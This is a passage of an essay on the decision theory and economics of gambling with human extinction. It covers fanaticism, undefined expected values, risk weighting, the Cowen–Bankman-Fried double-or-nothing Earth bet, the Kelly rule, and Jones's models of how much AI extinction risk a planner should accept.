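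Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. Those who reject fanaticism must turn down a trade like one of the devil's. They must also either treat gambles with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. The person above who accepted the first swap and refused the sixth treated the two offers differently, although they differ only in scale. The other two problems with rejecting fanaticism concern people in the distant past and lead to Wilkinson's most original argument.

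Suppose we do not know how much good or bad there was in ancient India, and we must choose between one sure unit of value today and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million units. The sure unit brings the total value of the world, past and present, up to a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by at most one unit. The gamble succeeds only one time in a million, but it can then make up a shortfall of up to ten million units. If our uncertainty about India is sufficiently spread out, a shortfall of up to ten million units is nearly ten million times as probable as one of up to a single unit. The gamble is then about ten times as likely to make the difference, whatever level we choose. It gives us a better chance of reaching every level, and it is hard to deny that such an option is better.

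But someone who rejects fanaticism may think the sure unit would be better if we knew exactly what happened in India, whatever that was. They can then predict, before reading any further historical research, that it would change their mind and in which direction. A person who maximises expected utility with a bounded function avoids this inconsistency, but only because they would choose the long shot for some possible histories of India. Their decision about a donation today still depends on people who died thousands of years ago.

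### Replies to Wilkinson

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds both this argument and the one about distant galaxies instructive but unpersuasive. He mainly objects that the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself. Lin's trip illustrates the conflict for the argument about India. Wilkinson faults his opponents for failing to choose now what they already know they would choose if they learned more, but Lin, who has linear values, makes the same mistake.

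Separability, the principle behind the Egypt objection, causes similar trouble for the fanatic. Let Z be the payout of a St Petersburg game, which is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on. If a separate fair coin lands heads, Earth gets 2Z and a distant planet gets 2. If it lands tails, Earth gets 2 and the planet gets 2Z.

1. Earth has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. This is the same prospect as Z, and the planet has it too.
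2. By separability, we can therefore replace Earth's payout with Z without making things better or worse, and then do the same for the planet. The original arrangement is as good as one in which each place gets Z.
3. But the total under the original arrangement is always 2Z + 2, while the total under the new one is always 2Z. The original is better by two units in every case.

Defenders of linear value can therefore criticise timid theories for violating separability only if they restrict the principle to exclude cases like this. Russell thinks that suitably restricted principles may still support fanaticism, but that every consistent position is very strange. Wilkinson later maintains that the premises of a similar argument about Egypt can survive these objections.

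Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reject fanaticism and argue that a person's attitude to risk may reasonably depend on the stakes. Tarsney (2023), by contrast, argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that we cannot satisfy all our intuitions against fanaticism if preferences never run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds and any outcome could be better or worse. Bounded functions, for example, avoid only some of the long shots that people dislike. On x/(x + 10 billion), a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion lives is five times as good as saving one life for certain. Avoiding that result with this kind of function requires a much lower ceiling, which leads to more of the extreme caution described above.

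*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating decision theory as a tool we can put aside when values are huge. That is reasonable for thought experiments about devils and muggers, but less helpful to someone who must decide whether to risk human extinction for an enormous benefit, because they still have to choose even if they use no theory.

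### A future with no expected value

All these arguments assume that a person with linear values can at least calculate the expected value of ordinary choices. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that they may be unable to do even this. He begins with the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on. Its expected value is the sum

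1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

If we add the terms in this order, the total approaches about 0.69. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so we can get any total by changing the order. Since nothing about the game determines the order, it has no expected value.

Wilkinson thinks humanity's future might be like this. If our descendants spread through space, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry their settlements so far apart that no disaster can affect them all. Each settlement might found new ones at least as fast as settlements die out. The total number of years they last is then certain to be finite, but very large totals are probable enough to make the average infinite. Most lives in such a future might also be miserable, so its value could be hugely positive or hugely negative.

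He represents this with a simpler distribution, the *Aquila game*, in which the probability density of a value v is

p(v) = a/(b + |v|^1.5)

where a and b are constants. For large values, the probability of exceeding V halves only when V quadruples, so the contribution of values up to V to the expected value keeps growing in proportion to √V. The same is true of the negative values. If we stop counting at V and −V, the two sides cancel. If we stop at V and −4V instead, the total falls without limit as V grows.

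Any chance of such a future, however small, leaves every option without an expected value. Expected value theory then cannot rank a donation that certainly saves a life above doing nothing, or a 90% chance of survival above an 80% chance. It does not even imply that two identical options are equally good. The formula for acceptable risk in the first section therefore gives no answer for linear values.

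Comparing options by the expected difference between them works when one option adds a life to every possible outcome, because the difference is always one life. It fails for an action that raises the probability of survival from 80% to 90%. The only difference that action makes is an added 10% chance of the Aquila game, so the expected difference is also undefined. Wilkinson argues that several existing extensions of expected value theory fail on his cases, but that a stronger one may succeed and so save linear value.

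Wilkinson argues that we do not know that exponential growth must eventually end, and that a small probability of it continuing forever is enough to create the problem. Someone can still escape the problem by ruling out futures above some enormous size, which makes the expected value finite. But that value will depend heavily on where they set the limit, as Weitzman found with catastrophic losses.

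A value function with both a ceiling and a floor gives every option a finite expected value without ruling anything out. A ceiling alone is not enough. If good lives have bounded value but suffering counts in full, the positive half of the Aquila game becomes finite while the negative half stays infinite, so every option has an expected value of minus infinity.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli wanted to ignore very small probabilities, and several philosophers have recently revived his idea because it seems to stop Pascal's mugger without putting a limit on value. The simplest version is to treat any outcome below some probability threshold as impossible. This version fails because we can divide "ten years of happy life" into millions of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold, and we would then have to ignore all of them.

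Beckstead and Thomas suggest an improvement they call *tail discounting*. We order a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, set aside a small probability at each end, say 1 in 100,000, and rank gambles by the expected value of what remains. We use the outcomes we set aside only to break ties. But this makes the threshold matter too much. A chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of saving one life that is just above it. And a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any sure good, though taking that chance is hardly less reckless than taking a 1 in 100,000 chance.

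Like Nicolaus's version, tail discounting does not affect gambles with humanity's survival in which neither probability is small. If a project has a 20% chance of causing extinction and an 80% chance of creating a larger world, both probabilities are thousands of times the threshold. With linear values, a world more than 25% larger still justifies the risk, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

The rule can even make a planner less careful. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 200,000, it falls in the part of the distribution that the planner ignores, so they would accept it for any improvement in the other outcomes. A planner who ranks gambles by expected value would require a gain of at least 0.0005%.

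### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* can also leave value linear. It suits the coffee drinker in the first section who wants to be sure of getting one cup. The theory transforms the probabilities with a risk function r. If the possible utilities are u₁, u₂, … from worst to best, a gamble is worth

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

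Each term counts the gain over the previous outcome. With r(p) = p², a function Buchak considers reasonable, an 80% chance of a gain counts as 64%, and a 1% chance counts as 0.01%.

The extinction gamble has only one possible gain, so it is worth r(p) × v(k), where p is the chance of survival. The next table shows how large a world is needed to justify various risks, with extinction set at 0 and the present world at 1.

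| How we rank gambles | 20% risk | 90% risk | One-in-a-billion chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, expected value | 1.25 | 10 | 1 billion |
| Linear, ignoring chances below 1 in 100,000 | 1.25 | 10 | no size is enough |
| Linear, risk-weighted with r(p) = p² | 1.56 | 100 | 10¹⁸ |
| Bounded, x/(x + 0.25), expected value | no size is enough | no size is enough | no size is enough |

Risk weighting makes every gamble less attractive but doesn't rule any out completely. Beckstead and Thomas point out that r(p) is above zero whenever p is, so r(p) × v(k) can be as large as we like if v has no upper limit. The theory is therefore reckless unless the value function is bounded. For the extinction gamble, linear value with r(p) = p² leads to exactly the same choices as the square-root value function without risk weighting. Combining this risk weighting with the bounded function in the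 table lowers the highest acceptable risk from 20% to 10.6%.

Some decision theorists doubt that extra caution of this kind makes much difference over a lifetime. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, illustrates their argument with a donor who can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Under r(p) = p², a single gamble is worth only about 0.01 of a cure. But over enough independent choices, good and bad luck average out, and always gambling will almost certainly cure more people than always choosing the sure cure. A donor who plans for the whole series should then follow expected value theory, even if they dislike risk.

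Wilkinson finds several exceptions to this argument, including decisions with particularly high stakes. Gambles with extinction are an especially clear exception, because no later wins can make up for a loss that ends the series.

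## 2022 to 2024: The double-or-nothing bet on the Earth

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give most of his fortune to charity, about a series of gambles with extinction. Conversations with Tyler published the interview that March as *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, and said he felt very strongly that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

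Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths were in non-interacting universes. If they shared a universe, he said, humanity might have colonised the second Earth eventually, so a duplicate might not double the value. Cowen told him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried wondered how anyone could know that this was really the bet, but agreed to treat it as a pure hypothetical. Cowen replied that Bankman-Fried would then keep playing until the St Petersburg paradox took him into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried said it might instead take him into "an enormously valuable existence". He never said that he would play, but he didn't object when Cowen assumed it.

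His caveat matters because, as with Bostrom's utilitarian, a chance of getting the prize by waiting lowers the risk worth taking. On a linear value function, one round of the game is worth only 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, so a planner should refuse if humanity has more than a 2% chance of settling the second planet without the gamble.

### The coin flip in court

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Caroline Ellison, the former head of his trading firm, Alameda Research, testified at his trial. According to a courtroom report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), she said he had talked about being willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as a win would make it twice as good.

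Judge Lewis Kaplan returned to this testimony in March 2024, when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* reports that Kaplan described a man who would flip a coin on the survival of civilisation if the odds of avoiding catastrophe were "imperceptibly greater". Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that he called this attitude a leitmotif of his judgement of the whole case.

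The judge used the coin flip as evidence that Bankman-Fried might do something very bad in the future. The conviction has no bearing on whether the bet on the Earth is a good one, since taking customers' money would have been a crime whether value is linear or satiable. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen connected the judge's remark to the interview, where he had offered a bet for twice as many Earths. Ellison's testimony described a different bet, in which the prize was a world twice as good.

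### No best time to stop

In each round of Cowen's game, humanity has a 51% chance of surviving, and the number of Earths doubles if it does. After n rounds, the chance of survival is 0.51ⁿ and the expected number of Earths is 1.02ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.0 |
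| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Someone with linear values therefore thinks playing 35 rounds, which would almost certainly destroy everything, is about as good as a guaranteed second Earth.

Each extra round in a plan raises its expected value by 2%, so no finite plan is best. But never stopping is the worst plan of all. The chance of surviving n rounds shrinks to zero as n grows, so endless play ends in extinction with probability one, after just over two rounds on average. Its expected value is zero, although the expected values of the finite plans rise without limit. A long finite plan gets its expected value from a very unlikely winning streak that leaves an enormous number of Earths when play stops. Endless play never reaches a point where anyone keeps them. In the St Petersburg game, by contrast, the coin decides when play stops, and the player always keeps the prize.

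A linear planner could choose a number of rounds in advance and stick to it. But if they win every round, the next one offers the same 2% improvement as the first, and they have no new reason to refuse it. If they reconsider after every win, they will follow the endless plan.

Bankman-Fried told Cowen that expected-value reasoning works nicely with finite numbers and gets very confusing with infinite ones, but this bet is troubling even when the game is finite. Suppose the game has to end after 43 doublings, when there is an Earth for nearly every one of the 10¹³ stars that Bostrom assumed for the Virgo Supercluster. Someone with linear values should then plan to play all 43 rounds, with about a 1 in 3.8 trillion chance of survival, because that gives the highest expected number of Earths, 2.3. This is an example of what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

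Ruin is certain in endless play partly because every Earth depends on the same coin. Consider a variation in which each Earth flips its own coin, and either becomes two Earths or disappears. Let d be the probability that all the Earths descended from the first one eventually disappear. This happens if the first flip fails, or if it succeeds and both of the resulting lines die out:

d = 0.49 + 0.51 × d²

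The relevant solution is d = 0.49/0.51, or about 96.1%, so endless play now has about a 3.9% chance of avoiding extinction. The expected number of Earths after n rounds is still 1.02ⁿ. A planner with linear values is therefore indifferent between the two versions for any fixed number of rounds, even though one of them is far more likely to leave someone alive.

### Which value functions refuse one round

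The next table gives the value of two Earths under several value functions, each scaled so that one Earth is worth 1 and extinction 0. A planner who maximises expected value takes the bet if 0.51 times the value of two Earths is at least 1.

| Value function | Value of two Earths | Expected value of one round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 2 | 1.02 | play |
| Power: x^0.98 | 1.97 | 1.006 | play |
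| Square root: x^0.5 | 1.41 | 0.72 | refuse |
| Logarithmic: 6 + ln x | 1.12 | 0.57 | refuse |
| Bounded: x/(x + 0.25) | 1.11 | 0.57 | refuse |

Someone who values outcomes by a power function xᵃ accepts the bet only if 0.51 × 2ᵃ ≥ 1, so anyone with an exponent below about 0.97 refuses. Anyone with a higher exponent plays every round, because the terms never change. Very slight curvature is enough to make someone turn down Cowen's game. They can refuse without believing that value has a ceiling, since the square root and the logarithm both grow without limit.

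A ceiling on value guarantees that the planner eventually stops. Once the world has more than 51% of the maximum value, a 51% chance of even a perfect world is worth less than keeping what exists. But this point may come very late. If x Earths have a value of x/(x + M), the planner accepts another round as long as there are no more than M/49 Earths. They refuse the first round if M is below 49, but if M is a billion, they stop only after winning 25 rounds in a row, which has about a 1 in 20 million chance of happening.

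These functions measure the value of different numbers of Earths. As with Jones's formula, a planner could think that consumption per person has sharply diminishing value and still take the bet, because a second Earth means more people rather than richer ones. Bankman-Fried seems to have added up lives in this way. Earlier in the interview, he said he was not very compelled by research on life extension because, as Cowen had just said, society can replace people fairly cheaply.

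### Twice as many Earths or twice the value

Some people defend the bet by changing the prize to a world slightly more than twice as valuable as the present world and everything its future might hold. They argue that the bet sounds mad only because we imagine a prize we don't value that highly. A world without ageing or suffering might be worth that much, even if a second Earth might not.

If we rank gambles by expected value, this defence is correct, but close to true by definition. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by the gambles we would accept, so under their definition someone who refuses this gamble doesn't think the prize is that good.

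The defence also replaces Cowen's question with an easier one. Cowen specified the size of the prize and left Bankman-Fried to judge its value. If we specify the value instead, we still have to ask how large a world would have that value, which depends on the value function.

| Value function | Earths needed to double the value once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 2 | 4 | 8 |
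| Square root: x^0.5 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Logarithmic: 6 + ln x | 403 | 66 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bounded: x/(x + 0.25) | impossible | impossible | impossible |

On the bounded function, the present world already has 80% of the maximum value, so nothing could be twice as good. Someone with these values who is told that the prize is twice as good should reply that no such prize exists. Stipulating that it does rules out the limit on value that leads them to refuse the bet.

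Changing the prize also makes the problem of repeated play worse. If each win doubles the value, a person with a square-root or logarithmic function, who would have refused Cowen's original game, gains 2% in expected value from every round. For them, as for the person with linear values, planning to play another round always raises expected value, but never stopping leads to certain loss. Menger's larger prizes restored the St Petersburg paradox in much the same way. Within expected value theory, only a ceiling protects against this, because it limits how many times value can double (29 times if M is a billion).

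Someone who judges value directly rather than through gambles could also agree that the prize is more than twice as good and still refuse the bet, like the coffee drinker who wants to be sure of one cup. With the risk function r(p) = p² from the previous section, a 51% chance of doubling the current value is worth only 0.52 times the current value.

### The Kelly rule

Professional gamblers have their own reason not to stake everything on a favourable bet. The *Kelly rule*, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, gives the fraction of their money to stake when they can bet repeatedly. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the fraction is 2p − 1. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, for which the fraction is 20% on each flip. At Cowen's odds, it is 2%.

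To see where this comes from, suppose a gambler stakes a fraction f in every round. Each win multiplies their money by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds a proportion p of the bets will win, so the logarithm of their money grows at an average rate per round of

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This rate is highest when f = 2p − 1. The next table applies it to 1,000 rounds at 51% for a gambler who starts with $1.

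| Stake in each round | Expected money | Median money |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | $1.49 | $1.22 |
| 10% | $7.37 | $0.05 |
| 100% | about $400 million | $0 |

Larger stakes raise a gambler's expected wealth, but beyond the Kelly fraction they lower the gambler's typical wealth. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives the example of a slightly biased coin, where a gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes as much as possible on every flip and is almost certain to be ruined eventually.

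Bankman-Fried rejected the Kelly rule for himself. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes a 2020 Twitter thread in which he considered a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. He said the rule would have someone with $100,000 stake about $10,000, but he would probably stake $50,000. He explained that the rule assumes logarithmic utility, while his own was closer to linear because the global problems he cared about would cost trillions of dollars to solve.

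Constantin's first objection is that donations have diminishing returns. A donor funds the best projects first, and the tenth large grant to an organisation usually does less good than the first. This is a good reason to doubt that twice the money does twice the good, but it doesn't apply to Cowen's game, where the prize is another Earth rather than money that someone has to find ways to spend.

The second is that the Kelly rule does not depend on logarithmic utility. The logarithm appears because repeated bets multiply a gambler's money, and someone who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction. Constantin concludes that anyone who wants the most money in the long run should follow it, unless they are willing to base their decisions on extremely improbable winning streaks.

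This is true if wanting the most money means wanting to be ahead in nearly every case. But a person with linear utility wants the highest average, and after any finite number of rounds, betting everything still gives the highest average. The Kelly rule gives them no reason to change their goal. The economist Paul Samuelson was a prominent critic of the rule on similar grounds. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), such critics disputed the claim that every investor should bet this way, not the mathematics.

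The rule doesn't determine how much a second Earth is worth either. It applies to a gambler who can choose how much to stake and expects many more bets, whereas Cowen's player has to stake everything and might be offered only one round. Taken literally, the rule also forbids even a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing everything, as Bernoulli's logarithm does. To accept any risk of extinction, we have to give extinction a finite value, which is an ethical judgement that can't be derived from a betting rule.

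## 2023 to 2025: Economic models of growth against extinction risk

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* uses figures that economists have estimated from everyday behaviour, such as how much people pay to avoid small risks of death, whereas Cowen left Bankman-Fried to decide for himself how much a second Earth is worth. Jones presented two models of AI in a May 2023 lecture, which Markus' Academy (2023) summarised, and a working paper followed in November. In one model, which we can call the *stopping model*, a planner decides how long to run an AI that brings rapid growth and a constant yearly risk of extinction. In the other, the *adoption model*, the planner either rejects AI or accepts the whole risk at once in return for permanently faster growth.

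### When to switch it off

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate g while AI runs, and each year of running it carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, after which any survivors consume the same amount, c, forever. With extinction at zero, expected welfare is

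e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ

where N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. N and ρ change welfare by the same factor for every T, so they don't affect the best time to stop.

Another year of AI costs each person δ × u(c) in expected utility and gains them g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the cost has risen to equal the gain, which happens when

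v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Someone who dies loses u(c) for each year they would have lived. Dividing by u′(c) converts this loss into money, and dividing by c compares it with what they spend in a year. If γ is at least 1, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and eventually it is too valuable to risk for more growth.

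To estimate v today, Jones starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. He puts consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. He sets present consumption to 1 and chooses the constant ū in the CRRA formula so that v(1) is 6 for every γ.

### A one-in-three chance of extinction

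Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, and he first sets the yearly risk of extinction at 1%, a figure he describes as made up. With these values, the planner stops when v reaches 10.

If γ is 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c is 4. Consumption must therefore grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The probability of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7. That is a gain of only 57%, which takes four and a half years.

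| γ | Value of a year of life | Final consumption | Years of AI | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The planner with logarithmic utility gains less from this gamble than the 55-fold rise in consumption suggests. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected utility is only 6.7. If the planner stopped after 20 years instead, the extinction risk would be 18% and expected utility would be 6.55. Continuing past 20 years therefore accounts for almost half of the risk but raises expected utility by only 2%.

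If γ is below 0.9, the planner never wants to stop. With a linear utility function that matches Jones's calibration, u = 5 + c, the value of a year of life falls towards one year's consumption as people get richer, so 10% growth is always worth a 1% risk. As in Cowen's game, every longer plan is better than any shorter one, but running AI forever makes extinction certain.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, it is best never to start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones points out how sensitive the logarithmic case is, since doubling the made-up yearly risk shortens the best run of AI from 40 years to none.

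The results are just as sensitive to the value of life. In a later paper, Jones uses 2023 data to put American consumption per person at $56,000, so a year of life valued at $250,000 is worth about 4.5 years' consumption. With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 2%, the planner should now run AI for about five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10%. At a yearly risk of 1%, the acceptable total rises from 33% to 42%.

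The risk people would accept also depends on their income. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would accept a yearly risk of 2%, while the richer one would refuse even 1%. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports Jones's view that poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk for this reason. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

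### Growth without AI

In the stopping model, growth ends when the planner switches AI off. Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, instead lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over time. For a planner with nearly logarithmic utility, these changes can shorten the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15, and in another case they leave the planner no reason to start AI.

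We can see why from the exact logarithmic case. With g at 10%, δ at 1% and a discount rate of ρ, the planner now stops when

6 + ln c + 0.02/ρ = 8

The right side is 8 rather than 10 because AI adds only 8 percentage points to ordinary growth. The new term on the left is the value of future ordinary growth, which people lose if they die. At a discount rate of 5%, ln c can rise to 1.6, so AI runs for 16 years. At 1%, the new term is already 2, so the planner never starts AI. The discount rate had no effect in Jones's version because consumption stayed constant forever after AI stopped.

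Houlden also considers a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk. He assumes that safety work during the pause lowers the yearly risk by a tenth or a twentieth. The pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth. At best it adds 3.27% to the value of the future.

Planners with sharply curved utility, who are the most cautious, gain least from making AI safer because they already plan to use it only briefly. In Jones's original version with 30% growth, a planner with γ at 2 stops after about five years, at a total risk of just under 5%, so reducing the yearly risk by a tenth lowers the total by less than half a percentage point. A logarithmic planner runs AI for 80 years at a total risk of 55%, and the same reduction lowers the total by almost four points. Houlden then calculated the best length of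 pause, but reported in August 2025 that an error had made his code miss the optimum in some cases. With the corrected code, pauses are optimal in cases where γ or the discount rate had seemed to rule them out.

His extension also considers the case where AI makes the population grow. Each percentage point of population growth then cancels a percentage point of yearly extinction risk, because total welfare is linear in the number of people. If population growth is at least as high as the risk, another year of AI is never worse for the planner than stopping, even if γ is 3.

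### The adoption model

In Jones's other model, AI kills everyone with probability δ as soon as the planner adopts it, and otherwise brings permanently faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner adds up everyone's utility over time. After allowing for discounting, births and deaths, each year's total counts 2% less than the previous year's at the same standard of living.

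With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. If people had the maximum utility of 7 from the start, welfare would be 7/0.02 = 350 for each person now alive. We can find welfare in the other cases by subtracting the shortfall, 1/c, which starts at 1 and shrinks as people get richer:

1. Without AI, ordinary growth reduces the shortfall by 2% a year, in addition to the 2% discount. The total shortfall is 1/0.04 = 25, and welfare is 325.
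2. With 10% growth, the total shortfall is 1/0.12 = 8.3, and welfare is 341.7.
3. With an immediate *singularity*, by which Jones means infinite consumption, there is no shortfall, and welfare is 350.

The acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for infinite consumption. Jones's general formula for the singularity gives the same answer. With v at 6 and the yearly discount at 2%, it is

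acceptable risk = 1/(1 + 6(γ − 1)) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × 0.02/0.02)

For γ = 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2. Present utility is a seventh below its maximum, so higher consumption can add at most that much. Once we discount the future, ordinary growth would make up half of this shortfall without AI, so AI adds only the other half.

The next table gives Jones's results, including cases where AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

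| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that rejecting it fits with economists' usual preference for γ above 1. But if we choose γ above 1 because we dislike what lower values imply about extinction, we can't use the model as independent evidence for caution.

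### Why longer lives matter so much

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Extra consumption can only move utility closer to its ceiling, while extra years of life add to the person-years the planner counts, which the ceiling doesn't limit. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units.

When the death rate falls by half a percentage point, the yearly discount on total utility falls from 2% to 1.5%, so the future contains a third more discounted person-years. That gain alone justifies a risk of 1 − 3/4 = 25%. For γ = 2, including the singularity's effect on consumption raises the acceptable risk to 1 − 0.75 × 0.929 = 30.4%. As γ rises, the benefit from consumption shrinks towards zero and the acceptable risk approaches 25%.

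This result depends on Jones's assumption of a fixed birth rate, under which the population grows faster when fewer people die. If births fell enough to keep population growth unchanged, the total number of person-years would be the same as without the longer lives, and the acceptable risk for a singularity with γ at 2 would return to 7.1%. The planner values longer lives because they increase the number of people alive at any time, and would value extra births just as highly.

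harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, makes population growth itself the variable and asks what happens if its value levels off. In his example, population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if lives count linearly, 36% if value is logarithmic in population, and 8% with a CRRA function of population.

The 36% figure is unreliable, however, because the calculation gives the present population no value. harsimony sets the starting population to 1, arguing that shifting a utility function makes no difference, but the logarithm of 1 is zero, the same value he gives to extinction. With a starting population of eight billion, the logarithm is 22.8, and a doubling justifies a risk of only about 3%.

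### Discounting the future less

In the adoption model, planners who care more about the distant future accept less extinction risk if AI brings only wealth. When Jones reduces the yearly discount in the singularity case from 2% to 0.55%, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3. If the discount falls to zero, no risk is acceptable. Ordinary growth will eventually make people rich without AI, so a patient planner has less reason to take a risk to get there sooner.

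If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91% for both values of γ. The yearly discount is 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so the future with AI contains 11 times as many discounted person-years. In his example, a planner who refuses a 10% risk of extinction to gain infinite wealth will accept a 90% risk to lower the death rate.

Most of this increase comes from population growth that continues forever. Jones replies that his conclusion still holds with a fixed number of births each year, as in the first section's formula. In that formula, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of 50%, which is still very large but far below 91%.

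Jones revised the adoption model before publishing it. Houlden describes a version that separates how much people discount their own future from how much the planner discounts later generations. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years makes a life only a third more valuable to the person living it, which justifies a 25% risk. The planner can then give full weight to future generations without accepting a 91% risk.

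*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the journal article, replaced the working paper that December. Jones's slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) summarise the article's acceptable risks as 33% for logarithmic utility, 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves mortality, even if the planner doesn't discount later generations. The figure for γ = 2 is less than half the working paper's 4.9%, while those for logarithmic utility and longer lives are similar. The working paper's claim that lower discounting makes longer lives worth a 90% risk does not carry over to the article. Bostrom's model of the same benefit counts only people who are already alive, so it does not need to discount later generations.

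### How far to trust estimates of γ

Economists estimate γ from ordinary choices, such as how much insurance people buy, how they divide their savings between safe and risky investments, and how much they postpone spending when interest rates rise. A household with an even chance of consuming 10% more or 10% less than usual next year would give up about 0.5% of its consumption to remove the uncertainty if γ is 1, and about 1% if γ is 2. Yet in the stopping model, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk of extinction from 33% to 4%.

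harsimony says that people's measured γ is around 1.5, but gives no source. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* also includes 1.5 in its range of γ values. At this intermediate value, the planner in the stopping model accepts an 8% risk, and the planner in the adoption model accepts a 16.7% risk (1/4 × 2/3) in exchange for a singularity.

Even a precise estimate of γ would not establish how much risk is acceptable, because ordinary choices provide evidence only about the part of the utility curve where people live now. Suppose γ is 2 up to ten times present consumption and 1 above that. Then utility is 7 − 1/c at first and 6.9 + 0.1 × ln(c/10) afterwards. Households' insurance choices would not distinguish this function from Jones's. But it has no upper bound, so it allows a risk of about 25% for a millionfold increase in consumption and any risk short of certainty for an infinite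 one, whereas Jones's function never allows more than 14.3%. The singularity results therefore depend mainly on the assumption that γ is the same at every level of consumption.

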